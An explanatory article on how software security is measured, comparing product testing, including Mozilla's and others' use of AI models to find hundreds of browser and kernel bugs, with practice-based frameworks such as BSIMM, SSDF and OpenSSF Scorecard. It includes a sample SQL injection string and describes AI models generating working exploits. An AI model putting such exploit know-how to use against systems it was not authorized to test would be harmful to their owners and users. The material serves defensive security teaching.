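# Measuring software security: testing products versus evidence about development practices

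## What measuring software security means

Software security is a program's ability to keep to its owner's rules while someone tries to make it break them. Under the rules Böhme (2024) describes in *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*, an attacker must not be able to read data they have no right to see, change data they have no right to change, or disrupt the service for everyone else. Buyers, insurers and regulators want to know how well a given product meets that standard, but no instrument measures it, so they judge indirectly. Some test the product and count the flaws they find, while others check whether the developer works in ways that should lower the risk. The two groups disagree about a good deal, partly because they use a few basic words loosely.

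### Vulnerability, exploit and risk

Suppose an online shop has a page where a customer types an order code and sees the delivery address. Behind the page, the shop's program sends a command to a database in SQL, the language in which most databases take commands. A careless programmer builds the command by pasting in whatever the customer typed:

```
SELECT address FROM orders WHERE code = '<typed text>'
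```

A customer who types an order code gets one address. If an attacker instead types `x' OR '1'='1`, the quotation mark after the x ends the code early, and the database treats the rest as part of the command. It then looks for orders where the code is x or 1 equals 1. Because 1 always equals 1, the page returns every address in the table.

The weakness in the program is a vulnerability, which is something an attacker can use to break a security rule. The *vulnerability* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, lists more than a dozen wordings of this idea. *Vulnerability*, from CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, adds that the rule may be implicit. For example, the rule that customers may see only their own orders counts even if nobody at the shop wrote it down.

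The text that the attacker typed is an exploit, which Brooklyn College's *Information Security* defines as a tool that misuses a vulnerability to attack a system. The defence-industry group ND-ISAC reprints NIST's definition of risk as a function of how likely a bad event is and how much damage it would do. The same careless line of code is a small risk in a hobby shop with forty orders and a large one in a hospital. It may pose no risk on a machine that no outsider can reach, because a vulnerability does no harm without a capable attacker and a path to it, as the engineers' association IEEE notes.

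Programmers call this fault SQL injection, and they have long known how to prevent it. A parameterized query sends the command and the customer's text separately, so the database never reads the text as a command. The widely used database MySQL has supported this method since 2004, according to *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI. Some developers instead filter suspicious characters out of the input, which the two agencies call brittle and often easy to bypass. A tester who tries ten well-known attack strings may see the same result from a filtered form and a parameterized one, although only the parameterized form has removed the cause.

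### Bugs, flaws and the ways of finding them

The pasted command is a coding bug, a mistake in writing the program. Suppose the programmer fixes it, but the shop numbers its orders 1001, 1002, 1003 and doesn't ask for a password to view them. An attacker can read every address by trying each number in turn. Each line of code does what the programmer intended, but the design is wrong. *Avoiding the Top 10 Security Flaws* (Arce, Clark-Fisher and colleagues, 2014) calls this deeper kind of defect a flaw.

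McGraw, in *Software [In]security*, estimates that bugs and flaws each account for about half of security defects. The figure comes from his own experience and Microsoft's, and his firm sold design reviews, so it is best read as a rough guess, though he was well placed to make one. Lecturers in a 2011 Stanford course went further, telling students that the most important flaws they found were not coding mistakes. Precise shares would be hard to establish anyway, because bugs and flaws overlap. McGraw lists SQL injection as a bug, but Arce and colleagues, including McGraw, list the habit behind it, mixing data with commands, as a design flaw. The mistake is a bug when it occurs in one careless line, but it becomes a design decision when a company builds all its database commands that way.

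People look for these defects in four main ways. In a penetration test, hired experts spend a limited time trying to break into a system, either working through planned test cases or following their hunches. Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes or other faults. Static analysis searches the source code without running it, usually for patterns that often indicate defects. In a design review, experienced people go through the system's design, ask what an attacker could do at each point, and check whether the design guards against it. McGraw called design review labour-intensive and wrote that scanning tools could not automate it.

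In the shop, a static analysis tool would probably flag the pasted command. It would miss the consecutive order numbers because they match no dangerous pattern, though a person using the site might notice them within minutes. Austin, Holmgreen and Williams (2013), in *A comparison of the efficiency and effectiveness of vulnerability discovery techniques*, found a similar division in three systems for storing health records. Planned manual penetration testing found the most design flaws, static analysis found the most coding bugs, and no technique found every type of vulnerability.

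*Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (Elder, Zahan and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison on OpenMRS, a medical records system of almost four million lines. Static analysis again found the most vulnerabilities, but testers who followed their hunches found more of the severe ones, and each technique caught some that the others missed. The work took four graduate students a combined eleven months of full-time and twenty months of part-time effort, plus the coursework of a large class. Neither team knew how many vulnerabilities its systems contained, so the results rank the techniques against one another but don't show how many vulnerabilities they all missed.

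### Why security is hard to measure

Engineers can measure the reliability of a pump by running many pumps and recording the average time between failures. Woody and Ellison (2017), in *Software Assurance Measurement*, explain why this method works poorly for software. Hardware often fails through wear, which follows statistical regularities. A software defect is present from the day of release but has no effect until an unexpected condition triggers it. That condition may almost never arise in ordinary use, but an attacker looks for it. Chess, in *Metrics That Matter*, writes that traditional quality testing treats users as wandering at random over a program's features, while attackers seek out the corner cases. A million customers can type order codes into an online shop's form without incident, and this gives almost no evidence about whether some string would empty a database table. Security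 depends on the best attempt a motivated adversary will ever make, which may be better than any the tester made.

Security also depends on what surrounds the program. One example is seL4, a small operating-system core of about 8,700 lines of code. Researchers wrote some 200,000 lines of mathematical proof about it, and in 2013 they published a proof that it keeps one program's information from leaking to another. About four years later, as Böhme recounts, other researchers discovered Spectre, a weakness in processors. To save time, processors predict which instructions come next and start on them early, and the resulting small differences in timing can reveal secrets. Nobody had found a mistake in the seL4 proof, but it covered a model of the machine that left out timing, so seL4's guarantee of confidentiality no longer held on such hardware.

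The deepest difficulty is that "this program is secure" means that certain things will not happen, and nobody can observe that. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, works out the consequences. Call Y the set of systems that will never suffer a bad outcome. A single break-in shows that a system lies outside Y. No observation shows that a system lies inside it, because the break-in may come tomorrow. It follows that evidence can correct some claims about security and can never correct others:

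- "Every system that does X is secure." One break-in at a system that does X refutes this.
- "Every system that does not do X is insecure." To refute this, someone would have to produce a system that skips X and is known to be in Y. Nobody can know that of any system, so the claim is safe whatever happens.

Much security advice takes the form "you must do X to be secure". New attacks keep adding requirements, but no possible observation could show that one is unnecessary. Herley mentions having used a password of six lower-case letters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without trouble. That does not show the password was safe, and no such experience could refute the claim that it was unsafe.

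This result limits both approaches. Passing a test does not show that a product is in Y, and experience cannot prove that recommended practices are necessary. Sometimes people do not know which events to rule out. Google added an image-cropping tool to Android in 2018, and Böhme reports that researchers did not discover until 2023 that the cropped-away part of the picture was still in the file. A test for this would have been simple to write if anyone had thought to require that the cropped-away part be deleted.

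Herley's proof applies to claims about an open-ended future, so it doesn't rule out testing a claim with a time limit. For example, evidence could disprove the claim that products built a certain way will have fewer reported vulnerabilities over the next two years than similar products built otherwise. But that claim is about reported vulnerabilities, and somebody still has to argue that those track security. At a 2016 NIST workshop, NIST researcher David Flater described the whole problem as one of prediction more than measurement. He argued that security has no unit and that in most cases it would be nonsense to call one program five times as vulnerable as another.

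### Practices, and three things called outcomes

Outcome-based assessment judges security by testing the finished product, attacking it, or recording what goes wrong in use. Practice-based assessment judges it by the development activities the maker carries out. At the shop, an outcome-based assessor types odd strings into the form. A practice-based assessor asks whether the coding rules forbid pasted commands, whether anything enforces the rules, and what share of the developers have had security training, which is one of Chess's examples. A static analysis tool can provide evidence for both kinds of assessment. Its list of faults describes the product, while running it every night and acting on the results is a development practice.

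One advantage of practice-based evidence is that an assessor can collect it before the product ships. Chess calls counts made after release a trailing indicator, and a developer that releases a major version every five or six years would wait that long for each reading. But the practice view still depends on outcomes, because the reason to care about a practice is that it improves products. Black and Fong (2016), in *Report of the Workshop on Software Measures and Metrics*, observe that if comprehensive metrics existed, it would be straightforward to work out which development methods lead to secure systems. No such metrics exist, so researchers who want to test a practice must first choose an outcome to test it against.

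"Outcome" can mean three things here. The first is the number of faults found in tests, which depends on both how many there were and how hard the testers looked. The second is the number of vulnerabilities reported after release. Researchers usually count these as CVEs, the entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, though one entry may cover many bugs. The third is the one users of the software care about, harm from real attacks, such as stolen records and halted services.

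The number of vulnerabilities in a product can be a poor guide to the harm they cause. In 2023 a criminal group called Cl0p used SQL injection, the fault in the shop's form, to steal data through a file-transfer product made by Progress. Between May 31 and June 15 Progress issued patches for three critical vulnerabilities. Three would be an unremarkable CVE count, since large vendors patch dozens of vulnerabilities in an ordinary month, many of which no attacker is known to have used. Yet the security firm Emsisoft estimated that the thefts affected 2,769 organizations and almost 95 million people, according to Security Boulevard's *CISA, FBI Push Software Developers to Eliminate SQL Injection Flaws* (2024).

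Most studies nonetheless use test findings or reported vulnerabilities as stand-ins for harm, mainly because victims often don't report break-ins and, when they do, may not know which fault let the attacker in. Participants in the 2016 workshop asked for a public repository of computer break-ins, like those US agencies keep for aircraft incidents and faulty medical devices. Even with perfect records, harm would be an awkward measure of a developer's work, since it also depends on whom attackers chose to target and how quickly customers installed the patch. Using these stand-ins is therefore reasonable, but it assumes that fewer known faults mean less damage later. Flater (2018), in *Bad security metrics*, writes that few security metrics predict well enough for the ways they are used.

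### From penetration tests to surveys of practice

In the 1990s, checking a program's security mostly meant penetration testing, in which hired testers attacked it from outside without its source code. In 1999, McGraw's company released what he describes as the first security code scanner, which caught only very simple bugs and raised many false alarms. The first books and university classes on software security appeared in 2001, according to the early survey *Software Security*, and design reviews became more common over the following years. Around 2005, Chess, who worked for a company that sold code analysis, still described penetration testing as the usual way to measure software security. He complained that testers on a fixed schedule looked for a few serious problems to justify their fee. The latest step was to study the developers themselves, through surveys such as the Building Security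 In Maturity Model (BSIMM), which records the security activities that firms carry out. This sequence follows a summary by the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *On AI Security*. McGraw co-founded the institute and helped to create BSIMM, so this history comes from the side that favors evidence about development practices.

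## The case for judging software by testing it

Many security engineers don't see the shift from attacking products to studying developers as progress, and would rather attack the product. In 2026, AI models made such attacks far cheaper. In the best-documented case, Mozilla's engineers fixed more security bugs in the Firefox web browser in April 2026 than in all of 2025.

### Why look at the product

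Attackers deal only with the finished software. If someone types odd strings into the shop's order form, whether they get the addresses depends on how the form handles that input, whether or not the programmers took a security course. If development practices matter only through their effect on the form, an assessor may as well test the form directly.

A test also produces a result that other people can check. If a tester reports that typing `x' OR '1'='1` into the shop's form returns every address in the table, the shop's owner can type the same text and see the same result. The programmer can then rewrite the query and repeat the test to see whether the fix worked. A finding that most of the developers have had security training is harder to act on, because people can disagree about what it implies for the form's security.

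Testing also doesn't require the maker's cooperation. A hospital that asks a vendor how it reviews code may get no answer or a promotional one, but it can still hire someone to attack a trial copy. For the same reason, evidence from testing products appeals to people who want companies to be liable for defects in what they sell.

Finally, a buyer who asks only for a result leaves the developer free to choose the method. In Computer Weekly's *Security Think Tank*, a practitioner describes auditors who wanted companies to install sensors for unauthorized Wi-Fi access points. The sensors picked up hundreds of harmless signals from tablets and passers-by and did little to protect company data. The practitioner instead installed a system that required approval for any Wi-Fi connection, documented how it exceeded the requirement, and satisfied the auditors. The column favors having outsiders test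 the finished software, but it also supports some attention to practices, calling for every developer to have a certified baseline of security training.

### How Mozilla tested Firefox

Firefox was a hard target because Mozilla's staff and outside researchers had fuzzed it for years, and because it runs each website in a sandbox, an isolated process with few privileges, so an attacker who takes over a page must still break out into the privileged main process.

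Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes early trials in which models such as GPT-4 read risky code and listed suspected faults, but too many of these were wrong. A model can generate a false report with almost no effort, but an engineer has to spend time ruling it out. Results improved in February 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic. According to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*, a scan of nearly 6,000 files yielded 112 distinct reports, 22 of which were security bugs.

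Mozilla then built its own harness, a program that gives a model tools and instructions and lets it work step by step, on top of the equipment it already used for fuzzing. The process ran roughly like this:

1. Engineers, helped by automated signals, choose a file or function worth examining.
2. A temporary virtual machine starts up with a model assigned to that file. The core instruction is that this part of the code contains a bug, and that the model should find it and build a test case.
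3. The model reads the code, guesses at a fault, writes an input that should trigger it, and runs that input in Firefox.
4. If the fault appears, the machine saves the report and the test case. If the model can't reproduce the fault, it drops the guess.
5. Mozilla removes duplicates of known bugs, and engineers assess, fix and ship the rest.

The model is told that a bug exists, but inventing one isn't enough because it must also make the browser misbehave. Many of the bugs involve misuse of memory, which a tool called AddressSanitizer reports when it happens, so the evidence doesn't depend on the model's word. For sandbox escapes, Mozilla let the model alter Firefox's source code, provided the altered code ran only inside the sandbox. This imitates an attacker who has already taken over a web page.

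Once the process worked, Mozilla could swap in better models. It got early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model then open only to selected organizations. Mozilla credited the model with 271 of the bugs fixed in Firefox 150, released in April, and rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Ordinary behaviour, such as visiting a web page, can trigger a high-severity bug. A moderate bug requires unusual and complicated steps from the victim, and a low-severity bug is a nuisance such as a safe crash.

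Mozilla gives a bug a high rating when it produces certain kinds of memory error, on the assumption that a determined attacker could exploit any of them. It generally doesn't build working exploits to confirm this, and a real attacker would usually need to chain several bugs together to get out of the sandbox. The policy is sensible for deciding what to fix, but it makes 180 an upper estimate of the number of bugs that would have been useful to an attacker.

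The programmer Simon Willison (2026) transcribed Mozilla's monthly totals. Firefox's engineers fixed 258 security bugs in 2025, about 21 a month and never more than 31. They fixed 61 in February 2026, 76 in March and 423 in April. The April total included the 271 from Mythos Preview, 41 reported by outsiders and 111 others that Mozilla found internally. About a third of those 111 also came from Mythos Preview, another third from other models, and the rest from older techniques such as fuzzing. AI therefore found roughly four fifths of the bugs fixed that month. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort.

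One of the bugs had been in the code for 15 years, in the part of the browser that handles captions on web forms. Another, in a feature for transforming documents, was 20 years old. In that one, a particular sequence of calls made the browser rebuild a table in memory and discard the old copy while other code was still using it. Programmers call this a use-after-free, and it is dangerous because an attacker may be able to put data they choose where the discarded copy was.

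A third bug shows how fuzzing can miss something simple. Firefox's layout code stored a number about table cells in a 16-bit field, which can't hold anything above 65,535, and a check was supposed to enforce that limit. The model's test case was a very small program that used a special setting for cell height to get past the check and then added more than 65,535 rows. A fuzzer that generates pages at random is unlikely to combine that setting with such a long table, and Mozilla's fuzzers hadn't caught the bug in years of running.

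The logs of failed attempts were useful too. Researchers had previously escaped the sandbox by tampering with prototypes, the shared objects from which other JavaScript objects inherit their behaviour. Mozilla then made the prototypes in the privileged process unchangeable by default. In the logs, its engineers saw the models try this route many times and fail. Repeated failures by a capable attacker are stronger evidence that a protection works than its inclusion in a design document.

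This evidence strongly supports testing. Mozilla was already a careful developer. It paid outsiders for finding bugs, had an internal team of attackers and had long been moving code into safer languages. A survey of its practices would probably have rated it well, but none of those practices revealed that hundreds of serious bugs were still in the browser. Earlier tests hadn't revealed this either, which complicates the case for testing.

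### Whether anyone can find all the defects

In Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (2026), Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, writes that browser makers privately accepted for years that they would never eliminate zero-days, which are vulnerabilities that attackers can use before the maker has a fix. They aimed only to make attacks expensive. An attacker needs just one bug and can spend months of skilled labour looking for it, while the defender has to cover everything. Fuzzing reaches some parts of the code much better than others. Elite researchers cover the gaps by reasoning through the source code, but there are few of them.

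Holley argues that AI models can now do what those researchers do, at a price that lets defenders examine all the code. Mozilla had found no category or complexity of vulnerability that humans could find but Mythos Preview couldn't. It had also seen no bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. Holley takes this as a sign that future models won't uncover whole new kinds of vulnerability, because people designed Firefox in modules so that other people could reason about it. Holley also argues that defenders can eventually find every defect, because the number is finite.

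This argument depends on whether defenders can remove defects faster than new ones arrive, and before attackers find the ones that remain. To do that, defenders need a detector at least as good as the attackers', fixes that add few new bugs, and code that changes slowly enough for the detector to keep up. Saying that defects are finite adds little, because that is true of any program of finite length and was equally true in 2005.

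Some simple arithmetic shows how these requirements interact. Suppose a program contains N vulnerabilities. Each month its developers find and fix a share d of them, a share p of the fixes each add a new vulnerability, and other code changes add I more. The total stops falling when

N = I / (d × (1 − p))

If new code adds 20 vulnerabilities a month, a monthly scan finds half of those present, and one fix in ten goes wrong, the total settles at about 44. Doubling the rate of new code doubles the total to about 89. Even with perfect scanning and fixes, the 20 added since the last scan would remain. These inputs are invented, and the totals are probably too low because the calculation treats every bug as equally easy to find, when in practice the easy ones are found first.

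The requirement about the detector is the hardest to check. Holley's evidence concerns kinds of bug, and a model that can find every kind may still miss many individual bugs. A team at Arizona State University led by Yan Shoshitaishvili got very different totals from similar models by changing how it used them. WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026* (2026) reports that the team first found about 300 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, with older GPT models. A newspaper had reported that Mythos found 479. The team attributed the higher total to better workflows, built similar ones, and reached about 600. After training its models on the properties of known vulnerabilities, it reached about 1,000. The team found flaws faster than it could write them up, so the kernel's maintainers can't have checked them all. Even so, a defender who had stopped after the first 300 would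 have left hundreds for an attacker with a better workflow to find.

Attackers may also get the same models. The Next Web reports that unauthorized users gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its restricted release, by guessing the model's web address through an outside supplier. Finding bugs and exploiting them are also closely related skills. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Firefox, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026), and produced 948 working exploits that gave an attacker higher privileges on Linux. The 81 Firefox vulnerabilities suggest that one thorough scan is not enough, though some may have entered the code after Mozilla's work in April.

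There is less evidence about the quality of fixes. *Vulnerabilities and Best Practices in an LLM World* (2026), which Josh Aas wrote for the Internet Security Research Group, the nonprofit behind the Let's Encrypt certificate service, warns that a fix can introduce a vulnerability. This seems likely to have happened among hundreds of patches made in a few weeks, but without a count of how often it did, nobody can put a realistic value on p.

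Google has concluded that scanning the whole of Chrome in bulk can't keep up with the pace at which developers change it. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes models that instead examine each proposed change before it enters the code. This directly lowers I in the arithmetic above, which may help more than scanning harder afterwards. The models also have to look beyond the change itself, since a small edit in one place can make previously safe code elsewhere vulnerable. Mozilla planned similar checks. Holley warns in a footnote that if AI tools write more of the code, programs may outgrow human understanding, and their bugs may become more complex at least as fast as the detectors improve.

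### Whether discoveries fell after the first wave

If Holley is right, the number of new vulnerabilities found in a well-scanned browser should eventually drop. Chrome's figures seem at first to show this. Google fixed 429 vulnerabilities in Chrome 149 in June, a record for one release according to SecurityWeek's *Chrome 149 Patches 429 Vulnerabilities* (2026). For Chrome 152 in August, Google (2026) listed 327 fixes. Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026) listed 230 for Chrome 153 in September, and the November notice of the same title listed 204 for Chrome 158 on November 17.

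Most of that decline disappears after adjusting for the release schedule. Chrome had been releasing a new version about every four weeks, but it went from version 153 to 158 in roughly ten weeks, or one version every two weeks. At those rates, 429 fixes in June and 204 in November both come to a little over 100 a week. The comparison is rough because smaller updates between versions also contain fixes.

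Fixes also lag behind discoveries. Many of the medium-severity bugs fixed in the August release had been reported in March, April or May, and one had been reported in September 2021. A team working through a backlog can ship hundreds of fixes while finding few new bugs, so the report dates of the most serious bugs are more informative than the number of fixes. Chrome 158 fixed six critical vulnerabilities, all of which people at Google and Anthropic had reported between mid-September and late October, with Claude's help in at least two cases. People were still finding serious faults months after the first wave, although the dates don't show whether those faults were in old or new code.

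Firefox's bug counts are harder to track because Mozilla changed how it counts. Its July advisory for Firefox 153 credited about 60 bugs individually and bundled others into three entries in the CVE catalogue. Starting in October with Mozilla's *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 158* (2026), each bug gets its own entry. TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026) reports 167 fixes in the next version, two weeks later. The April total of 423 also counted individual bugs, so the two figures are roughly comparable. The dates on Mozilla's advisories show a new version every two weeks that autumn, and two releases as large as Firefox 159 would bring a month's total above 300, lower than in April but about fifteen times the 2025 average. One release is weak evidence, particularly because OpenAI had been reporting bugs to Mozilla around that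 time.

Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), two members of the Firefox security team, likewise wrote in November in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that many recent releases had contained more security fixes. The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) reported in late November, in *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞*, that security fixes took 27% of Firefox's engineering effort, up from about 10% a year earlier. Ajit Varma, who runs Firefox, was still optimistic and said AI's speed was letting engineers patch weaknesses before criminals could use them.

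Attackers still had vulnerabilities to exploit, however. Chrome 153 fixed one for which an exploit was already in circulation, the seventh such case that year according to SecurityWeek's *Chrome 153 Patches Seventh Zero-Day of 2026* (2026). Seven is few compared with the hundreds of fixes in each release, but these cases are the closest to actual harm, and a steady fall in them would be better evidence for Holley's position than any change in the number of fixes.

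Security specialists disagreed during 2026 about what comes next. Aas guessed that projects with enough money and motivation could remove perhaps 95% of their existing vulnerabilities by the end of the year. He added that a project might in theory reach zero but probably couldn't know that it had, which is a practical example of Herley's point. He was much more pessimistic about other projects. He thought most lack the money, staff or will for a thorough AI audit, and that attackers with the same tools will easily find their bugs. He also expected some to receive more reports than they can ever fix one at a time.

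Tony Anscombe of the security company ESET, reporting on the Arizona work for WeLiveSecurity, hoped that discoveries of flaws would peak and then subside. He thought AI might finish examining the past 30 years of software, which humans could never have done, and developers could then check new programs before release. He acknowledged that this might be misplaced optimism. The Arizona totals tripled as the method improved, so a lull may only mean that the current method has found what it can. Microsoft's monthly patches weren't slowing that summer either, covering 169 catalogue entries in April, 118 in May, 571 in June and 622 in July.

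On the evidence up to November, the optimistic case is most plausible for old code in a few well-funded programs, whose owners can scan repeatedly with new models and check every change. Even there, nobody has yet reported the drop in discoveries that optimists expect. The high totals are weak evidence for the pessimists, though, because a successful clean-up would also begin with many fixes.

### Measuring protections instead of bugs

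Some product tests look for built-in protections instead of bugs. The Cyber Independent Testing Lab, a nonprofit that Sarah and Peiter Zatko founded in the mid-2010s, examined compiled programs, the form customers receive, and recorded which protections each one had. It aimed to give software buyers the kind of independent comparison that consumer magazines publish about household goods.

These protections make bugs harder to exploit without removing them. One, address space layout randomization, loads parts of a program at unpredictable places in memory, so an attacker who gains some control over the program doesn't know where to direct it. Another marks the memory that holds data so the processor won't run anything there as instructions. A third puts a secret value, called a stack canary, next to the address the program will return to after finishing a task. An input that overflows its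 space and overwrites the address usually changes the canary too, and the program detects the change and stops.

A script can check thousands of programs for such features without source code or help from the vendor, and two people who run the same script get the same answer. Bug hunting is slower and less repeatable. When the lab surveyed the software inside home routers and similar devices in 2019, it found no general improvement in these protections over about fifteen years. Vendors who switch the protections on just to raise their results still make their software harder to attack.

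The method covers only the faults these protections address. Even if the shop's server had every one of them, an attacker could still take the whole table of addresses through the order form, because SQL injection doesn't corrupt memory. The lab's checks also partly overlap with the other kind of assessment. Switching on a stack canary usually takes one setting in the compiler, the tool that turns source code into a finished program, so the lack of one is also evidence about how the product's maker works.

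## The case for judging developers by their practices

A compiler setting that adds stack canaries protects every program the developer builds with it, including future ones. Supporters of practice-based assessment think much of software security works this way, so they would rather examine how a developer designs, writes, checks and repairs its code than test one finished product by attacking it. Their assessment methods give a good picture of what developers do, but much less evidence about which activities make software safer.

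### Why look at the developer

Testing a finished product can reveal flaws too late to fix before launch. Suppose testers examine the shop's ordering system a week before launch. If they find the pasted database command in the order form, a programmer can rewrite that line in minutes. But if they find that anyone who knows an order number can see the order, the shop needs customer accounts and a way to check them, and it must either delay the launch or ship the flaw. In his book *Software Security*, McGraw writes that nobody can "test quality in" by removing bugs once the code is done.

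McGraw thinks penetration testing earned its reputation on networks, where it works better. As he explains in *Beyond the Badness-ometer* (Dr. Dobb's), experts largely agree on how to configure a network. The firewall should block certain ports, and the servers should have the latest patches. A tester can check each of these, and an administrator can usually fix any problems. A custom program has no such list of correct settings, and a problem deep inside it may be hard to fix quickly.

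Tests also cover only a small part of what a program can do. McGraw complained in 2006 that commercial testing tools sent input only through the port that carries web traffic, although programs also take input from their settings, outside libraries and other programs. Hired experts can look further, but the customer can't tell how much they missed. McGraw asks whether it is good or bad if they report two ways into a system that has five.

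Standard tests easily miss design flaws such as the shop's consecutive order numbers, because these flaws depend on what the program is for. This argument applies less to human testers. In a comparison by Austin, Holmgreen and Williams, their planned penetration tests found the most design flaws, though the comparison did not include design review.

The best argument for judging developers by their practices is that those practices also affect code that hasn't been written yet. A hospital that buys a records system may use it for ten years and install dozens of updates, and a test of the version on sale reveals little about the later ones. For a browser such as Chrome, a test report could be out of date within days. If a developer's tools reject any change that pastes a customer's text into a database command, that rule will also cover next year's code. The hospital also needs to know how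 the developer will respond when someone reports a vulnerability, and testing the product won't reveal that.

A developer that tests every release, or even every proposed change, as Google does with Chrome, has made testing one of its practices. Supporters of testing can fairly point out that AI has made this cheap, but the hospital would still want to know whether the developer really does it and what happens when a test fails.

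### The badness-ometer

McGraw calls automated security tests "badness-ometers", with a scale that runs from "deep trouble" to "who knows" and has no reading for "secure". If a program fails a canned test, which sends the same prepared attacks to every program, its developers have serious work to do. Passing shows only that the program withstood those attacks.

The tools McGraw had in mind were crude. He contrasted them with real attackers, who take a program apart, work out how it operates and make it misbehave. Mozilla's AI models worked much more like those attackers, so his complaint about shallow testing has less force in 2026. He is still right that passing a test doesn't prove a product secure, since people kept finding vulnerabilities in Firefox for months after the large clean-up in April, but "who knows" understates how much we learn when a product passes a hard test.

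McGraw wanted developers to keep testing. He hoped everyone would buy a badness-ometer, because the results might shock them into building software differently. He also thought simple tests suited buyers of off-the-shelf software, who can reject a product that fails. In *ddj*, a message to a mailing list on secure coding, McGraw (2006) ranks penetration testing third among the practices he recommends. He writes that poor decisions when deploying software can undo careful design and code review, and that penetration testing is well suited to catching those decisions. He objected to starting with penetration testing. His company sold advice on running security programs, though that doesn't affect the argument.

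### BSIMM: interviewing firms

McGraw, Sammy Migues and Brian Chess created BSIMM in 2008 by studying nine firms known for effective software security programs. Black Duck, which sells security tools and services, now publishes it. The *BSIMM16 Report* (Black Duck, January 2026) covers 111 organizations, which employ about 223,700 developers according to the company's announcement (Black Duck, 2026).

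The model lists 128 activities, sorted into 12 practices and four domains. Governance covers running and measuring the security program, and Intelligence covers collecting knowledge about attacks, designs and standards. SSDL Touchpoints covers examining designs and code during development. Deployment includes penetration testing, configuration and maintenance.

*Infiltrating Security into Development*, by Weir, Migues and colleagues, describes how an assessment works. Every participating firm must have a software security group, the staff who run its security program. Assessors hold about 20 interviews with the group's leader, some of its members, and people elsewhere in the firm who do security work or are affected by it. The assessment takes about a month of a consultant's time. In an interview titled *Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM)* (Young and McGraw, 2016), McGraw explains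 that assessors ask open-ended questions instead of reading out a list of activities, and then decide which activities the answers describe. He says firms that score themselves tend to be overoptimistic. His claim is plausible, but it also gives firms a reason to pay for an official assessment.

The firm receives a scorecard with a 1 beside each activity it carries out, next to the number of participants that do the same. Black Duck's *BSIMM14* (2023) prints the scorecard of an example firm that performs 41 of the 126 activities then in the model. Five of its lines, covering some of the most common activities, look like this:

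| Activity | Firms doing it (of 130) | Example firm |
|---|---|---|
| Security checkpoints during development | 118 | – |
| Incident response | 117 | 1 |
| External penetration testers | 114 | – |
| Automated code review tools | 112 | 1 |
| Testing inputs at the edge of the allowed range | 110 | 1 |

The example firm lacks the most common activity in three of the 12 practices, and Black Duck advises it to work out whether it needs them. Black Duck adds that firms have no inherent reason to adopt every activity, so 41 isn't a score out of 126. Nor does a firm that performs 60 activities necessarily make safer software. A 1 also doesn't show how well a firm performs an activity. A bank that reviews its payment code line by line and a bank that skims it might both get a 1 for code review.

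### SSDF: a list of recommendations

BSIMM describes what firms do. The Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), from NIST, instead recommends what they should do. It sorts its practices into four groups:

- **Prepare the Organization** covers people, rules and tools. The shop would write down that database commands must use parameterized queries, and make someone responsible for enforcing this.
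- **Protect the Software** covers keeping the code safe from tampering. The shop would limit who can change its code, and a software vendor would also give customers a way to check that a release is genuine.
- **Produce Well-Secured Software** covers design, coding, review, testing and safe default settings. A design review at this stage might catch the consecutive order numbers.
- **Respond to Vulnerabilities** covers finding, fixing and learning from vulnerabilities after release. When someone reports one pasted command, the shop would fix it and then search the rest of its code for others.

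NIST divides each practice into tasks and gives examples of how to carry them out, but developers may choose other methods. The framework doesn't produce a score. A developer can use it as a plan, and a buyer can ask the developer to explain how it performs each task or to sign an attestation, as US federal agencies have done. NIST also lists existing documents that support each practice, including BSIMM, so agreement between the framework and BSIMM isn't independent evidence that a practice works.

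### Scorecard: automatic checks

Interviews are impractical for the millions of open-source projects, many of which have no staff to interview. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, offers a free tool called Scorecard that checks a project's public code repository for signs of particular practices and scores each check from 0 to 10. One check looks for compiled programs stored among the source files. Scorecard's documentation rates this risk as high because reviewers can't read such files the way they read source code.

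The overall score is a weighted average. A check weighs 10 if the risk it addresses is critical, 7.5 if high, 5 if medium and 2.5 if low. Suppose a project has results for only three checks:

| Check | Score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code review | 8 | 7.5 | 60 |
| Fuzzing | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Licence | 10 | 2.5 | 25 |
| Total | | 15 | 85 |

The project's score is 85 / 15, or about 5.7. Setting up fuzzing and scoring 10 on that check would raise the score to 9.0. Deleting the licence file would lower it to 4.0, although the file does nothing to stop an attacker. A single low-weight check matters much less in the full tool, which has more than a dozen checks, but the average still mixes very different things. Two projects could both score 5.7 even if one reviews every change and the other reviews none.

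The tool can also measure practices inaccurately. A project whose members review one another's changes by email may score badly on code review, because the tool mostly looks for approvals recorded on code-hosting sites. The fuzzing check looks for signs that a project has set up fuzzing, so a project can pass it while ignoring the crashes that fuzzing finds. Scorecard's developers also keep changing the checks, so a project's score can change even if its practices stay the same.

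OpenSSF says it doesn't intend Scorecard to be a definitive report or a requirement for all projects. Since version 5, users can ask narrower questions, such as whether a project's owners have archived it and stopped work. For a buyer with a specific worry, the answers are probably more useful than the average score. Several teams of researchers have studied whether projects with higher scores have fewer vulnerabilities.

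### Common practices and effective practices

All three instruments are based on the assumption that the listed activities lower risk. BSIMM counts how many firms carry out each one, but this can't confirm the assumption, since an activity can be common without lowering risk.

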